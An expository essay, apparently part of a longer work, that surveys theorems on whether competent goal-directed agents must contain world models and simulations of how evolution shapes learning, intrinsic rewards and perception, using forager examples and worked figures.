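Many researchers have hoped to avoid models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by repeatedly sensing and acting, without an internal model. Richens and colleagues describe several AI systems that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit model, and ask whether these systems really work without any model. To answer this, they keep the environment fixed and vary the goal.

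The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability, called a transition probability. There are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other by some series of actions. A world model here is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, with every estimate close to the true value.

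A goal is a condition, such as being at the river, to bring about immediately, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, such as reaching the river, then drinking, then returning to the nest. The number of subgoals in the sequence is its depth. A goal can also allow alternatives, such as "crack a nut or find a companion who can". The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that chooses an action given a goal and everything that has happened so far.

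Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth *n*,

probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − *δ*) × best possible probability of success

where *δ* is a failure rate between 0 and 1. If the best possible agent reaches the river 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. The agent doesn't have to satisfy the axioms behind expected-utility theory, which current AI systems don't satisfy anyway.

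From this they prove that the agent's policy contains an approximate world model. This is a stronger kind of result than Savage's because it concerns the environment's actual transition probabilities, whereas the beliefs that Savage's postulates let us attribute to an agent needn't be true. Richens and colleagues point out that it may even be possible to assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts completely at random.

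### Recovering a probability from bets

The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and recording which alternative it chooses. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a simple version of the calculation.

Suppose that a blow from a particular stone cracks a nut with probability 0.3. The forager can meet its goal in two ways. It can raise its left paw, strike *n* nuts one after another, and crack at most *k* of them, or it can raise its right paw, strike *n* nuts, and crack more than *k*. Its choice of paw is therefore a bet on how many nuts will crack, and an optimal forager always bets on the likelier outcome.

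We now repeat the question for every *k* from 0 to *n*, and let *M* be the number of times the forager bets on "more than *k*". Nayebi's estimate of the transition probability is

(*M* − ½)/*n*

or zero if this is negative. With ten nuts, the chance of cracking at most two is 38% and the chance of cracking at most three is 65%. The forager therefore bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most *k*" from then on. *M* is 3, so the estimate is 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 100 nuts, the chance of cracking at most 29 is 46% and the chance of cracking at most 30 is 55%, so *M* is 30 and the estimate is 0.295.

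| Nuts struck (*n*) | Values of *k* at which the forager bets on "more than *k*" | Estimate | True probabilities that lead to the same bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | Anything below 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 0.25 | About 0.26 to 0.355 |
| 100 | 0 to 29 | 0.295 | About 0.296 to 0.306 |

The calculation uses only the forager's choices of paw, not observations of it striking nuts, so those choices must contain the information about how often nuts crack. The same procedure works for every other transition probability.

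The policy could contain this information even if the forager never learned anything during its life. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have "learned" a model, but the proof applies equally to a forager born with all the right bets. If nuts have been equally hard for a million years, natural selection could have produced those bets. The theorem therefore supports the claim about world models but not the claim that selection favours learning. To support both claims, the probabilities have to differ between lives, so that no inherited bets are right everywhere.

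The bets can also reveal false beliefs. If the forager planned well but thought that half of all blows crack a nut, it would switch sides near *k* = 50 when striking 100 nuts, and we would recover its mistaken figure of about 0.5. Richens and colleagues similarly prove that if an agent performs well by the standards of its own model, instead of in the real environment, their method recovers that model.

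### How accurate the model has to be

For an agent with failure rate *δ* on goals up to depth *n*, Richens and colleagues show that the recovered estimate of a transition probability *P* is off by at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For the nuts, with *P* = 0.3, a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 has a maximum error of about 0.065. If the agent is allowed a failure rate of 90%, the maximum rises to about 0.2, but with the same failure rate at depth 10,001 it falls to 0.02. So even an agent with a low success rate must have accurate information if it maintains that rate over very long sequences.

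The formula allows ignorance of rare events. Suppose one berry in a thousand is poisonous. A perfect agent at depth 101 could have an estimate of that probability that is off by 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so it could be competent by this standard while treating the berries as safe.

Richens and colleagues also tested the recovery on trained agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action led to only some of the states. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour and made them more competent by lengthening the recordings. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error was roughly inversely proportional to the square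 root of the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average regret stayed below 4%, so an agent that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error.

This is encouraging because real agents are also better at some tasks than others. An animal that navigates well, for example, may be bad at opening latches. But an environment with 20 states is tiny, and Richens and colleagues leave finding procedures that scale up to future work.

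### Goals that need no model

An agent whose goals all concern the next moment doesn't need a model of its environment. Suppose a forager wants fruit to fall immediately, and can either shake the tree or throw a stone at it. If shaking works 30% of the time and throwing works 20% of the time, the best policy is to shake. The same is true if the figures are 90% and 10%. The forager only needs to know which action is better, and a habit can encode that without an estimate of how often either action works.

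Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for goals of this kind places no useful limits on the transition probabilities, so no procedure could recover them from the policy. Similarly, in the first row of the table, where the forager strikes only one nut, its bets reveal only that cracking is less likely than not.

With longer goals, the forager has to compare combinations of events. Suppose it needs three nuts to survive the night and can either try to crack ten small ones or search for one large cache. To choose the better plan, it needs to know how often a blow succeeds, how likely it is to find the cache, and how these chances combine. Knowing only that a blow usually fails isn't enough.

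The foragers in the earlier models of learning chose one meal at a time, and no meal affected the next, so habits were enough for them. Selection favors a model of the environment only when tasks include early actions that change what the animal can do later.

### Whether animals meet the assumptions

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could replace some explanations of why intelligence evolved. The either-or goals involve only simple navigation by a single agent. But if an animal had to achieve such goals at the first attempt, perhaps because failure could kill it, it would need a world model that could support abilities such as planning and imagination. On this view, the evolution of these abilities doesn't require special environmental or social pressures, such as the unpredictable food supplies or complicated social lives that other researchers have proposed.

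I think this goes further than the theorem, which shows what a broadly competent agent must contain but not that selection rewards broad competence. The leaf-eater in the first berry example had one goal and achieved it with one action. To explain why some lineages needed to achieve many deep goals and others didn't, we would have to look at their circumstances. Unpredictable food and complicated societies are plausible causes.

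The mention of death also conflicts with the proof's assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption allows the agent to attempt the same transition many times. But a dead forager can't return to its nest, and a forager that has eaten the last nut can't strike another. Perhaps a similar theorem holds for environments with irreversible mistakes, but this one doesn't cover them.

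The theorem also measures performance against the best possible agent, without accounting for brain size. An animal might leave more offspring if it used less energy, even if it was bad at most goals. In that case selection wouldn't produce the competence that the theorem assumes.

### Random choices and uneven performance

The proof by Richens and colleagues requires a deterministic policy, but many AI systems choose partly at random, and selection can favour random choices, as it did with the mixed lineage. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies if the failure rate is below one half.

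The restriction is needed because an agent can achieve at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about nuts. A forager that tosses a coin to decide which paw to raise, and then strikes the nuts, wins half its bets, and no agent can win more than all of them. Cifuentes's guarantee weakens without limit as the permitted failure rate approaches one half. For the nuts, with 100 tries, the maximum error is about 0.07 when the failure rate is 10% and about 0.16 when it is 49%.

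Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime. A quick randomised test relies on well-known facts about arithmetic, while the efficient deterministic test requires deeper mathematics. Similarly, an agent that can randomise may succeed with a worse understanding of its environment, but it still needs some understanding.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent must achieve. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so competence at all of them demands a lot. He needs only goals with two alternatives, which are far fewer, though their number still grows exponentially. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, faster than the original 1/√*n*.

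Nayebi makes a different change. He replaces the requirement that the agent do well at every goal with a requirement that its average regret be low. He also allows random policies. His argument starts from the cost of a wrong bet. If one side of a bet wins with probability ½ + *m*, and the agent picks the other side with probability *w*, its regret is

*w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

When the better side wins 80% of the time, *m* is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75*w*. An agent that always picks the wrong side wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, so it loses three-quarters of what it could have won. When the better side wins 51% of the time, the regret is only about 0.04*w*.

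An agent with low average regret can therefore guess on close bets but must usually be right on lopsided ones. If its average regret is 3% and half of its bets are at least as lopsided as 80 to 20, it can be wrong on at most 8% of those. In the nut example, close bets occur only when *k* is near 30, so errors there barely change the estimate. Nayebi uses this to prove that the recovered model's average error is small if average regret is low and *n* is large. This probably explains why the recovery worked on the trained agents, which did well on average but failed at some goals.

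### When the agent can't see everything

All of these bets assume that the forager knows which state it is in, but a real forager can't see whether a snake is behind the tree. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to know when part of its environment is hidden. Cifuentes extends their theorem to such environments, though Nayebi notes that the goals in this extension are still fully observed.

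In a partly hidden environment, we can no longer infer the true transition probabilities from an agent's low regret, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. For example, the forager may hear a rustle behind the tree half the time because one snake moves half the time, or because two snakes take turns. If the forager could never tell these cases apart by anything it observes or does, its success can't depend on knowing which is true.

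Nayebi therefore asks what the agent must be able to predict about its future observations. For example, the forager might bet on whether it will hear a rustle if it walks to the tree and shakes it. A single bet shows only whether the forager's policy treats a rustle as more or less likely than not. Nayebi proves that this limit is unavoidable, since an agent can make the same optimal bets in two environments with different probabilities.

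To recover the actual probability, he lets the agent choose between betting on the rustle and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. We found the utility of berries from gambles on nuts and leaves in a similar way. If the forager prefers the rustle to a 55% lottery but prefers a 65% lottery to the rustle, its probability of hearing a rustle is probably between 55% and 65%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. With one lottery, the bound is 0.5, which is no better than always answering ½.

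Hidden states also make memory necessary. Suppose two clearings look identical, but yesterday the forager saw a snake in one and none in the other. A bet that the snake will appear wins 80% of the time in the first clearing and 20% of the time in the second. If the forager's memory is in the same state in both clearings, its policy must be the same in both. Its average regret over the two clearings is then at least 37.5%, so it can achieve low regret only if its memory distinguishes them.

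Nayebi also concludes from this that if conditions alternate, so that the same bet is good in one season and bad in another, a competent agent needs a lasting internal variable that tracks the season. He compares such variables to basic functions of emotion, which affect many kinds of behaviour at once, but he makes no claim about what the agent feels. He further concludes that if tasks come in separate groups, the agent's memory must contain the information each group needs. He calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't imply that the agent has a separate part for each group, since a single memory could hold all the information mixed together.

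### What the tasks leave untested

In all of these theorems, an agent needs only the information that its tasks test. If none of the forager's goals involve the far side of the river, it can be completely competent without knowing anything about what happens there. Nayebi writes that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

Rare tasks have a similar problem when the measure is average regret. If snakes feature in 1% of tasks, a forager can fail all of those tasks and still have an average regret of 1%. Those failures might matter more under natural selection, because one encounter with a snake can prevent a forager from having any more offspring. To apply the theorem to animals, we would have to weight each task by its effect on reproduction as well as its frequency.

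The kind of model an agent needs also depends on how it is tested. An agent that can achieve any goal in a fixed environment needs to know how likely its next action is to lead to ripe fruit and birds together. It doesn't need to know whether the fruit attracts the birds or the birds ripen the fruit, since both can produce the same transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

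Neither ability requires knowledge of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose two stones each crack half of all nuts, and the first fails to crack a particular nut. The second stone might crack exactly the nuts that the first can't, or exactly the same ones. The forager could know all the transition probabilities and still not know whether the second stone would have cracked that nut. Nayebi proves that competence at his tasks doesn't in general determine the answer to such questions.

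The theorems don't require the agent to perceive the world as it is, either. In Nayebi's partly hidden environments, the agent only has to predict its own observations. Whether selection favours true perceptions over useful ones is a separate question.

### A model that nobody consults

Even where the theorems apply fully, they show that an observer can recover a world model from the agent's policy, not that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent plans with the model. The observer finds the model by asking the forager about 101 different bets and calculating from its answers. The forager gets one goal at a time and may never combine those answers.

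The question about designs in the berry example therefore remains open. A forager that inherited the right paw for each of the 101 bets would pass the test perfectly. Its list of responses would contain the information that nuts crack 30% of the time, but the forager couldn't use this to decide whether to carry a heavier stone unless the list also covered that decision.

Whether such a list counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term for things as different as video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. For step 2 of the argument, the relevant kind of model is one that helps the agent choose actions by their consequences in new situations. Researchers have to look inside a real system to find out whether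 it has such a model, as those who probe neural networks for models and plans try to do.

### Ruling out lists of answers

A lookup table is a complete list of responses. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, shows why behaviour alone can't exclude one. If a black box appears to calculate some function, a table with an entry for each input we test would give the same outputs, however many inputs we test. But the table grows with every test, while a program that calculates the function stays the same size. If we know the box contains a program shorter than the smallest possible table, it can't be using a table.

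Harwood finds that a lookup table with *N* inputs and *N* outputs, all distinct, needs at least 2*N* × log₂(2*N*) bits for its entries, even with the best possible compression. For 1,000 tests this is about 22,000 bits. A box that passes all of these tests with a 10,000-bit program must do something other than look up answers, although it might still calculate a slightly different function.

The environment with 20 states and 5 actions illustrates how a limit on an agent's size could favour a model. It has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With *n* = 50, each requires 51 bets, so an agent has to get 102,000 answers right. Storing each answer as left or right would take 102,000 bits. But in each set of 51 bets, the correct answer changes only once, from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*", so an agent could store just the point where it changes. That takes about 6 bits per set, or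 12,000 bits altogether. Each point is roughly the transition probability multiplied by 50, so a list of these points is a world model.

The saving is far greater if the agent has to achieve every other possible goal too. A table would need an entry for each combination of goal and history, while 2,000 probabilities are enough to work out the best action for any combination. An agent with a small memory then has to calculate its actions, and calculating actions from transition probabilities and a goal is a kind of planning. This argument is only about storage, and it doesn't prove that no other short program would work. Planning also takes longer than looking up an action in a table.

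Commenters on Harwood's essay questioned how much the distinction matters. A program could simplify its input and then look up the answer in a small table, and one commenter argued that nearly all real programs mix calculation with lookup. He thought that knowing which algorithm a system uses is more useful than knowing that it isn't a table. Harwood agreed that there are many intermediate cases, but replied that a program's structure helps predict what it will do with untested inputs. The distinction matters for selection for the same reason, since the original argument is about challenges that nothing prepared the agent for.

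### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

Harwood's result is a small step towards solving the agent structure problem, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) provisionally describes this structure as a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to choose among those results.

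He imagines starting with a large class of policies and removing all those that perform badly across a wide range of environments. The range has to be wide, because otherwise a simple trick might be enough. For example, an agent that keeps to the left-hand wall will get through any maze without loops, and it needs no map to do so. He also removes policies with very long descriptions, to exclude lookup tables. The hope is that the remaining policies become more agent-like as the tests get longer, the required performance gets closer to the ideal, and the permitted descriptions get shorter. (They can't become too short, or no policy will perform well.)

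Altair says this is neither a theorem nor a conjecture, because most of the terms still lack mathematical definitions. He accepts that some policies might perform perfectly without any agent structure. He also warns that measuring performance with a utility function wouldn't imply that the surviving policies were utility maximisers, since they might score well while being much less consistent. Even a successful theorem might therefore support the claim about world models without establishing step 6.

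A single counterexample might not settle the question. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, says that one system that steers distant parts of the world without a model or planning could in principle disprove the idea. But he wouldn't be surprised if such a system worked only in very specific conditions, in which case the right response might be to restate the problem.

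In *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, Winter Cross (2026) proves a limited version of the link from behaviour to structure. Cross considers a series of ever-larger environments, each with more starting points and goals, and compares how fast different policies' total success grows. A finite lookup table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on one default action, so in the long run its success grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes that action. Any policy whose success grows faster than that of every such default policy therefore cannot be a finite lookup table.

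Cross represents policies as finite automata, machines that read an input one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of internal states. If a policy beats every default, its automaton must contain at least two loops that lead to different actions. These loops let it treat infinitely many inputs alike because the inputs share some pattern.

Cross acknowledges that this is a long way from an agent. A forager that eats whenever the last thing it saw was red, and walks on whenever it was blue, has two such loops. It can respond to infinitely many histories with only two habits and no world model. The result rules out the lookup table, but not habits and heuristics.

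### Where the goals come from

In every theorem about pursuing goals, the agent is given its goal. Richens and colleagues point out that their method completes a set with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning finds a policy from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a world model. Their method finds a world model from a policy and a goal.

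Each method needs two of the three to find the third. If all we know about a forager is that it walked past a pile of nuts, we can't tell whether it doesn't want nuts or doesn't expect to crack them. We can infer what it knows about nuts from its bets only because we know it is trying to win them.

The theorems assume that an agent's goals come from outside, but an animal's goals evolved. The theorems might still apply if the animal's needs amount to a varied set of goals, such as finding water one day and shelter the next. But an animal with Sterelny's simple hierarchy of drives may have only a few goals, most of them short-term, and so would need little information. An AI system that people train to follow thousands of different instructions fits the assumptions better, because people give it its goals.

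The same world model can also be used to pursue different goals, even opposite ones. Suppose one forager wants to crack as many nuts as possible, and another wants to keep them whole so that they grow into trees. Both do better if they know how often a blow cracks a nut.

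## Computer simulations of evolving learners, rewards and perception

The theorems describe agents that are already competent and don't explain how selection could have produced them. Simulations can partly show how, because researchers can let a population evolve and then inspect what its members inherit. But the researchers decide what can vary and what counts as success, and sometimes those decisions determine much of the result.

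### How learning can help evolution find a design

A design that is useless until every part is in place is hard for selection to produce. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each connection. The network improved the organism's chances of reproducing only if all 20 connections were right. There are 2²⁰ possible networks, a little over a million, and an organism with 19 connections right did no better than one with none, so selection could not favor networks that were nearly right.

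Each gene controlled one connection in the network and came in three forms. One form made the connection, another left it out, and the third left it undecided, as a switch the organism could set during its life. The organism tried random combinations of switch settings and stopped if it found the right network. Its offspring inherited its genes, including the undecided ones, but not the settings it had found.

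With learning, evolution found the right network after producing far fewer than a million organisms. Without learning, it never found it.

To see why, suppose that each organism gets 1,000 tries and that all its decided genes are right.

| Undecided genes | Possible settings | Chance of finding the right network in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
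| 5 | 32 | Almost 100% |

An organism with ten right genes now does much better than one with five, though neither was born with the right network. Selection can therefore accumulate right genes a few at a time. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Selection must still remove wrong genes, because a single one reduces the chance of success to zero. But organisms without any wrong genes need not be rare. If half of all genes start out undecided and the rest are equally likely to be right or wrong, about three organisms in 1,000 have no wrong genes.

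Learning also helps a discovery survive mating. Suppose an organism that can't learn has all 20 genes right, and each of its mate's genes has a 50% chance of being right. If their child takes each gene from either parent at random, it has a 0.3% chance of getting all 20 right. A child that can learn may make up for the right genes it didn't inherit. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an organism with the right genes could expect fewer than one equally good child if organisms couldn't learn and more than one if they could.

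This is the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. It doesn't require parents to pass on what they have learned. Hinton and Nowlan point out that inheriting learned skills directly would be difficult, because it would require working backwards from a skill to the genes that would have produced it.

In this example of the Baldwin effect, the right network never changes, and learning helps selection find it. Learning has a different role in Stephens's account, where it is advantageous because conditions change between generations.

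### Why learning can give way to instinct

If the environment is stable, selection can gradually replace what organisms learn with what they inherit. An organism with ten undecided genes needs 1,024 tries on average, and one with nine needs 512, so fixing one more gene saves 512 tries. Going from two undecided genes to one saves only two. Selection for inborn connections is therefore strong at first but weakens as more genes are fixed, and in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation there was very little pressure to fix the last few.

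How far inborn connections replace learned ones depends on how much time or danger each remaining try involves. An animal can go on learning the last few connections indefinitely if each try takes a second, but selection should favour an inborn answer if each try means tasting a berry that might be deadly.

The biologist Conrad Waddington described a similar process in development, which he called canalization. A trait that at first depends on environmental conditions comes to develop the same way whatever they are.

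So the Baldwin effect supports step 4 of the argument, because learning can make some designs much easier for selection to reach. Learning can also lead a lineage to a fixed policy, so an animal that acts on instinct may be descended from animals that had to learn the same behaviour.

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation doesn't show that selection produces learning, because they included the undecided genes from the start. They also assumed that an organism can recognise the right network when it finds it, and they accept that some such ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Kozielska and Weissing likewise had to protect learning until it became useful.

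*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* also points out that these organisms searched at random, which is not really learning. Hinton and Nowlan expected a better learning method to strengthen the effect. The more serious limitation is the task, which they chose because it is nearly impossible for evolution alone. They conclude that the Baldwin effect is important mainly to biologists who doubt that evolution usually has gentle slopes to climb. Evolution's success doesn't settle the question, because learning may have created some of the slopes.

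### Rewards that come from selection

An animal produces offspring too slowly to learn from its reproductive success, so it needs another sign that it is doing well. According to *Learning and evolution*, evolution may be able to provide one by turning some sensations into rewards that the animal generates for itself.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether organisms could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. They put adaptive and non-adaptive organisms into an artificial world and recorded which populations survived to the end of the simulation. Learning and evolution together were more successful at producing surviving populations than either was alone. This shows that selection can guide learning well enough to make it useful, but it does not establish what a good reward looks like, in particular whether it should simply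 match fitness.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) tested that directly in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward over time. Singh and colleagues kept the agent's reward separate from its fitness, which was the amount of food it ate in its life. They searched many possible reward functions for the one that led to the highest average fitness.

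In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in different corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened one, it had one step to eat the food before it escaped, and the box then stayed open for ten steps on average. The boxes stayed in place during an agent's life, but their positions differed between lives. In one version of the experiment, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life.

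Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best ones rewarded eating, but they also gave a hungry agent more reward when it had just opened a box than when it stood near one that was open or shut. Agents with this reward spent the half of their lives without food playing with the boxes, so they already knew the way to both when food appeared. They then ran back and forth between the boxes and got more food than agents whose reward depended only on eating, which mostly waited beside one box until it closed.

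A proxy goal can also be too strong. Some of the reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but these agents didn't take the time to eat.

### A planner that did worse than chance

In the second experiment, the agent learned a world model of how its actions changed what it observed, and at every step it followed the plan that was best according to the model. The agent lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. One worm was at the end of a corridor, and the agent could detect it only from the same square. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors.

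The model had a serious flaw because it used only the agent's current observation. It couldn't represent that the worm the agent had last eaten was gone, so it kept predicting worms where that one had been.

| What the agent's reward depends on | Average number of worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus doing things it hasn't done recently | 408.7 |

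The agent rewarded only for eating worms, which was also how the experimenters measured success, usually got stuck and ate about one worm in its life. An agent that wandered at random ate more than 50 times as many. The best reward added a bonus of 1 − 1/*c* for each action, where *c* was the number of steps since the agent had last taken that action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately brought no bonus, and repeating it after 20 steps brought 0.95. This bonus had nearly seven times the weight of eating, and it led the agent to move systematically from corridor to corridor. The agent's model was as bad as before, but the agent no longer relied on it to find worms.

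This qualifies step 2 of the argument. Choosing actions by their consequences works only as well as the agent can predict those consequences, so a planner with a bad enough model can do worse than an agent that doesn't plan.

The result also supports the explanation of proxy goals in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, where tastes make up for poor judgement. Singh and colleagues argue that a simple reward for fitness would be enough if an agent lived long enough in an unchanging environment and its learning method was sure to find the best policy. Their agents had short lives or faulty models, and the best reward compensated for those limits. Such a reward has to last, because a temporary bonus for opening boxes might have faded before the food appeared.

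However, part of the result is true by definition. The candidates included the reward that matched fitness, so the best candidate could not do worse than that reward. The experiments also show how large the advantage was and why it arose, but both depended on the researchers' choices. They included the bonus for neglected actions because they expected it to help, and they set how quickly boxes closed so that visiting both would be worthwhile. They found the best rewards by testing a large number of candidates, without simulating mutation or inheritance, so the experiments identify rewards that selection would favour if they arose. The agents tried to maximise reward because that is how reinforcement learning works. They did not compete with agents that had habits or a simple hierarchy of drives, so the experiments can't support step 6.

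### Rewards that keep changing

A fixed reward, like the inherited taste for winter fat, becomes a problem when the environment changes. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated animals whose rewards could change too. The animals, called Ents, moved around a world 20 metres square, ate plants and one another, mated and died. Bailey didn't score them, because he wanted to avoid setting a permanent objective. Success meant that the population survived.

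An Ent's reward had several components, each with its own weight. The Ent inherited these weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each component would bring. When it became a parent, it passed on both, as updated by its own experience.

The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but turned out to be harmful, did more of what was beneficial, and responded appropriately to new objects. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in a changed environment can only look for new ways to achieve the same objective, but here the objective changed too.

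But the parents in Bailey's experiment pass on the results of their experience, which Hinton and Nowlan's organisms couldn't do. This is closer to teaching than to genetic inheritance. The experiment shows that proxy goals can keep up with a changing world when each generation corrects them for the next. Tastes that changed only by mutation would adapt much more slowly. Bailey also chose the updating rule himself, and he doesn't claim that it produces the best possible rewards.

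### Whether selection favours seeing the truth

These agents differed in their rewards. Other simulations concern what an animal perceives and whether its perceptions have to be accurate to be useful.

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolved perceptions usually won't be accurate. Suppose a frog lays its eggs in slightly salty pools, and the eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. A frog that saw very fresh and very salty pools as the same colour would know which pools to avoid, even though it couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, where icons help people use their files without showing how the machine stores them. His view is called the interface theory of perception, and its strongest form holds that even space and time may have little basis in reality.

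Hoffman and his colleagues supported the theory with evolutionary games. In a typical game, two players take turns choosing territories that contain different amounts of some resource. A player can't see the amount, but only one of a few colours, and an inherited perceptual map determines which amounts produce which colour. More isn't always better, since an animal can die of thirst or drown. Hoffman and Singh (2012) report that perceptual systems tuned only to fitness "routinely outcompete those tuned to truth". (This is Manish Singh, a different researcher from the Singh of the reward experiments.)

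Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned this into a theorem about two strategies. Let *x* be what the animal perceives, *w* a possible state of the world, and *f*(*w*) the payoff in that state. The "truth" strategy finds the most probable *w* for each available *x*, and chooses the *x* for which that single state has the highest payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy chooses the *x* with the highest value of

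Σ *f*(*w*) × P(*w* | *x*)

which is the average payoff over all possible states, each weighted by its probability given *x*. The theorem shows that the fitness-only strategy does consistently better. According to *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, its advantage increases with the number of things the animal can perceive.

Suppose a forager can choose between a bush that rustles and one that doesn't. The rustling bush has a 60% chance of being empty and a 40% chance of holding ten berries. The quiet bush always holds one. A forager using the truth strategy treats the rustling bush as empty, since that is its most likely state, and chooses the quiet one. A forager using the fitness-only strategy chooses the rustling bush because its expected yield is 0.4 × 10 = 4 berries.

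Both foragers hear the same rustle, but the fitness-only forager chooses correctly because it uses accurate probabilities for the states of the bush. The other forager discards those probabilities and acts as though its best guess were certain. The fitness-only forager therefore doesn't win by perceiving less of the truth. Its strategy is to maximise expected utility, with payoffs as utilities, and by definition no strategy with the same perceptions can have a higher average payoff. The theorem therefore supports step 6 better than it supports the claim that selection hides reality.

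The winner could still do without the truth if the payoffs never change. It could store one number for each thing it perceives, such as 4 for a rustling bush and 1 for a quiet one, instead of keeping track of berries and probabilities. Prakash and colleagues explicitly assume fixed payoffs. They recognise that payoffs depend on the animal, on whether it is hungry or full, and on whether it is trying to eat or mate. But they hold all of these constant within the game, so there is one payoff function, which the animal knows.

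### From food to water

Suppose a forager lives on a slope with six places, numbered from the driest at the top (1) to the wettest at the bottom (6). Food is most plentiful halfway down. The forager can distinguish only three kinds of place, and the table compares two ways of grouping the six places into three kinds.

| Place | Food | Water | Percept tuned to food | Percept tuned to wetness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
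| 1 | 0 | 1 | Poor | Dry |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Fair | Dry |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | Good | Damp |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | Good | Damp |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | Fair | Wet |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | Poor | Wet |

Each day the forager comes across two of the places at random and visits one. When it is hungry, the percept tuned to food is the best possible and yields 4.6 units of food on average. The percept tuned to wetness yields 4.2, because it doesn't distinguish place 1 from place 2 or place 5 from place 6.

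Now suppose the forager is thirsty. "Poor" could mean place 1 or place 6, "fair" could mean 2 or 5, and "good" could mean 3 or 4. Each pair averages 3.5 units of water, so with the percept tuned to food, the forager does no better than if it chose at random. With the percept tuned to wetness, it gets about 4.6 units. If food and water are equally valuable, the percept tuned to wetness is better overall when the forager is thirsty on more than 27% of days.

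Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, simulated this kind of conflict by changing the earlier games. Each perceptual map assigned one of two colours to each of 11 resources, which had a fixed order. They counted a map as veridical, or accurate, if it preserved that order, so that all the resources of one colour came before all those of the other. About 1% of the possible maps qualify.

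Each simulation had 1,000 agents with random maps. In every generation, an agent made 100 choices, each from two to 11 resources. It knew the current payoff function, worked out which colour was worth more on average, and took a resource of that colour. Agents reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, and each part of a map had a one in 1,000 chance of changing colour in an offspring. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions.

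With one payoff function, the most common map at the end was accurate in only 8% of simulations. Most of these were accidents in which the best resources happened to lie near one end. The figure rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

The variety of an animal's needs matters more than their number. An animal with 2,000 unrelated needs would be unusual, but many of the randomly generated payoff functions were similar to one another. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two functions and varied how much they overlapped. When the two were almost identical, inaccurate maps won 90% of the time. Accurate maps won 91% of the time when the functions overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth.

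Prakash and colleagues seem to contradict this in a draft of their paper by claiming that more complicated changes in payoffs over time increase the pressure against accurate perception. But their theorem compares ways of using a given perceptual map, while Berke and colleagues compare the maps themselves. The thirsty forager should go by average payoffs, but this doesn't help it choose because its perceptual map has made all the averages equal.

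### What the perception games assume

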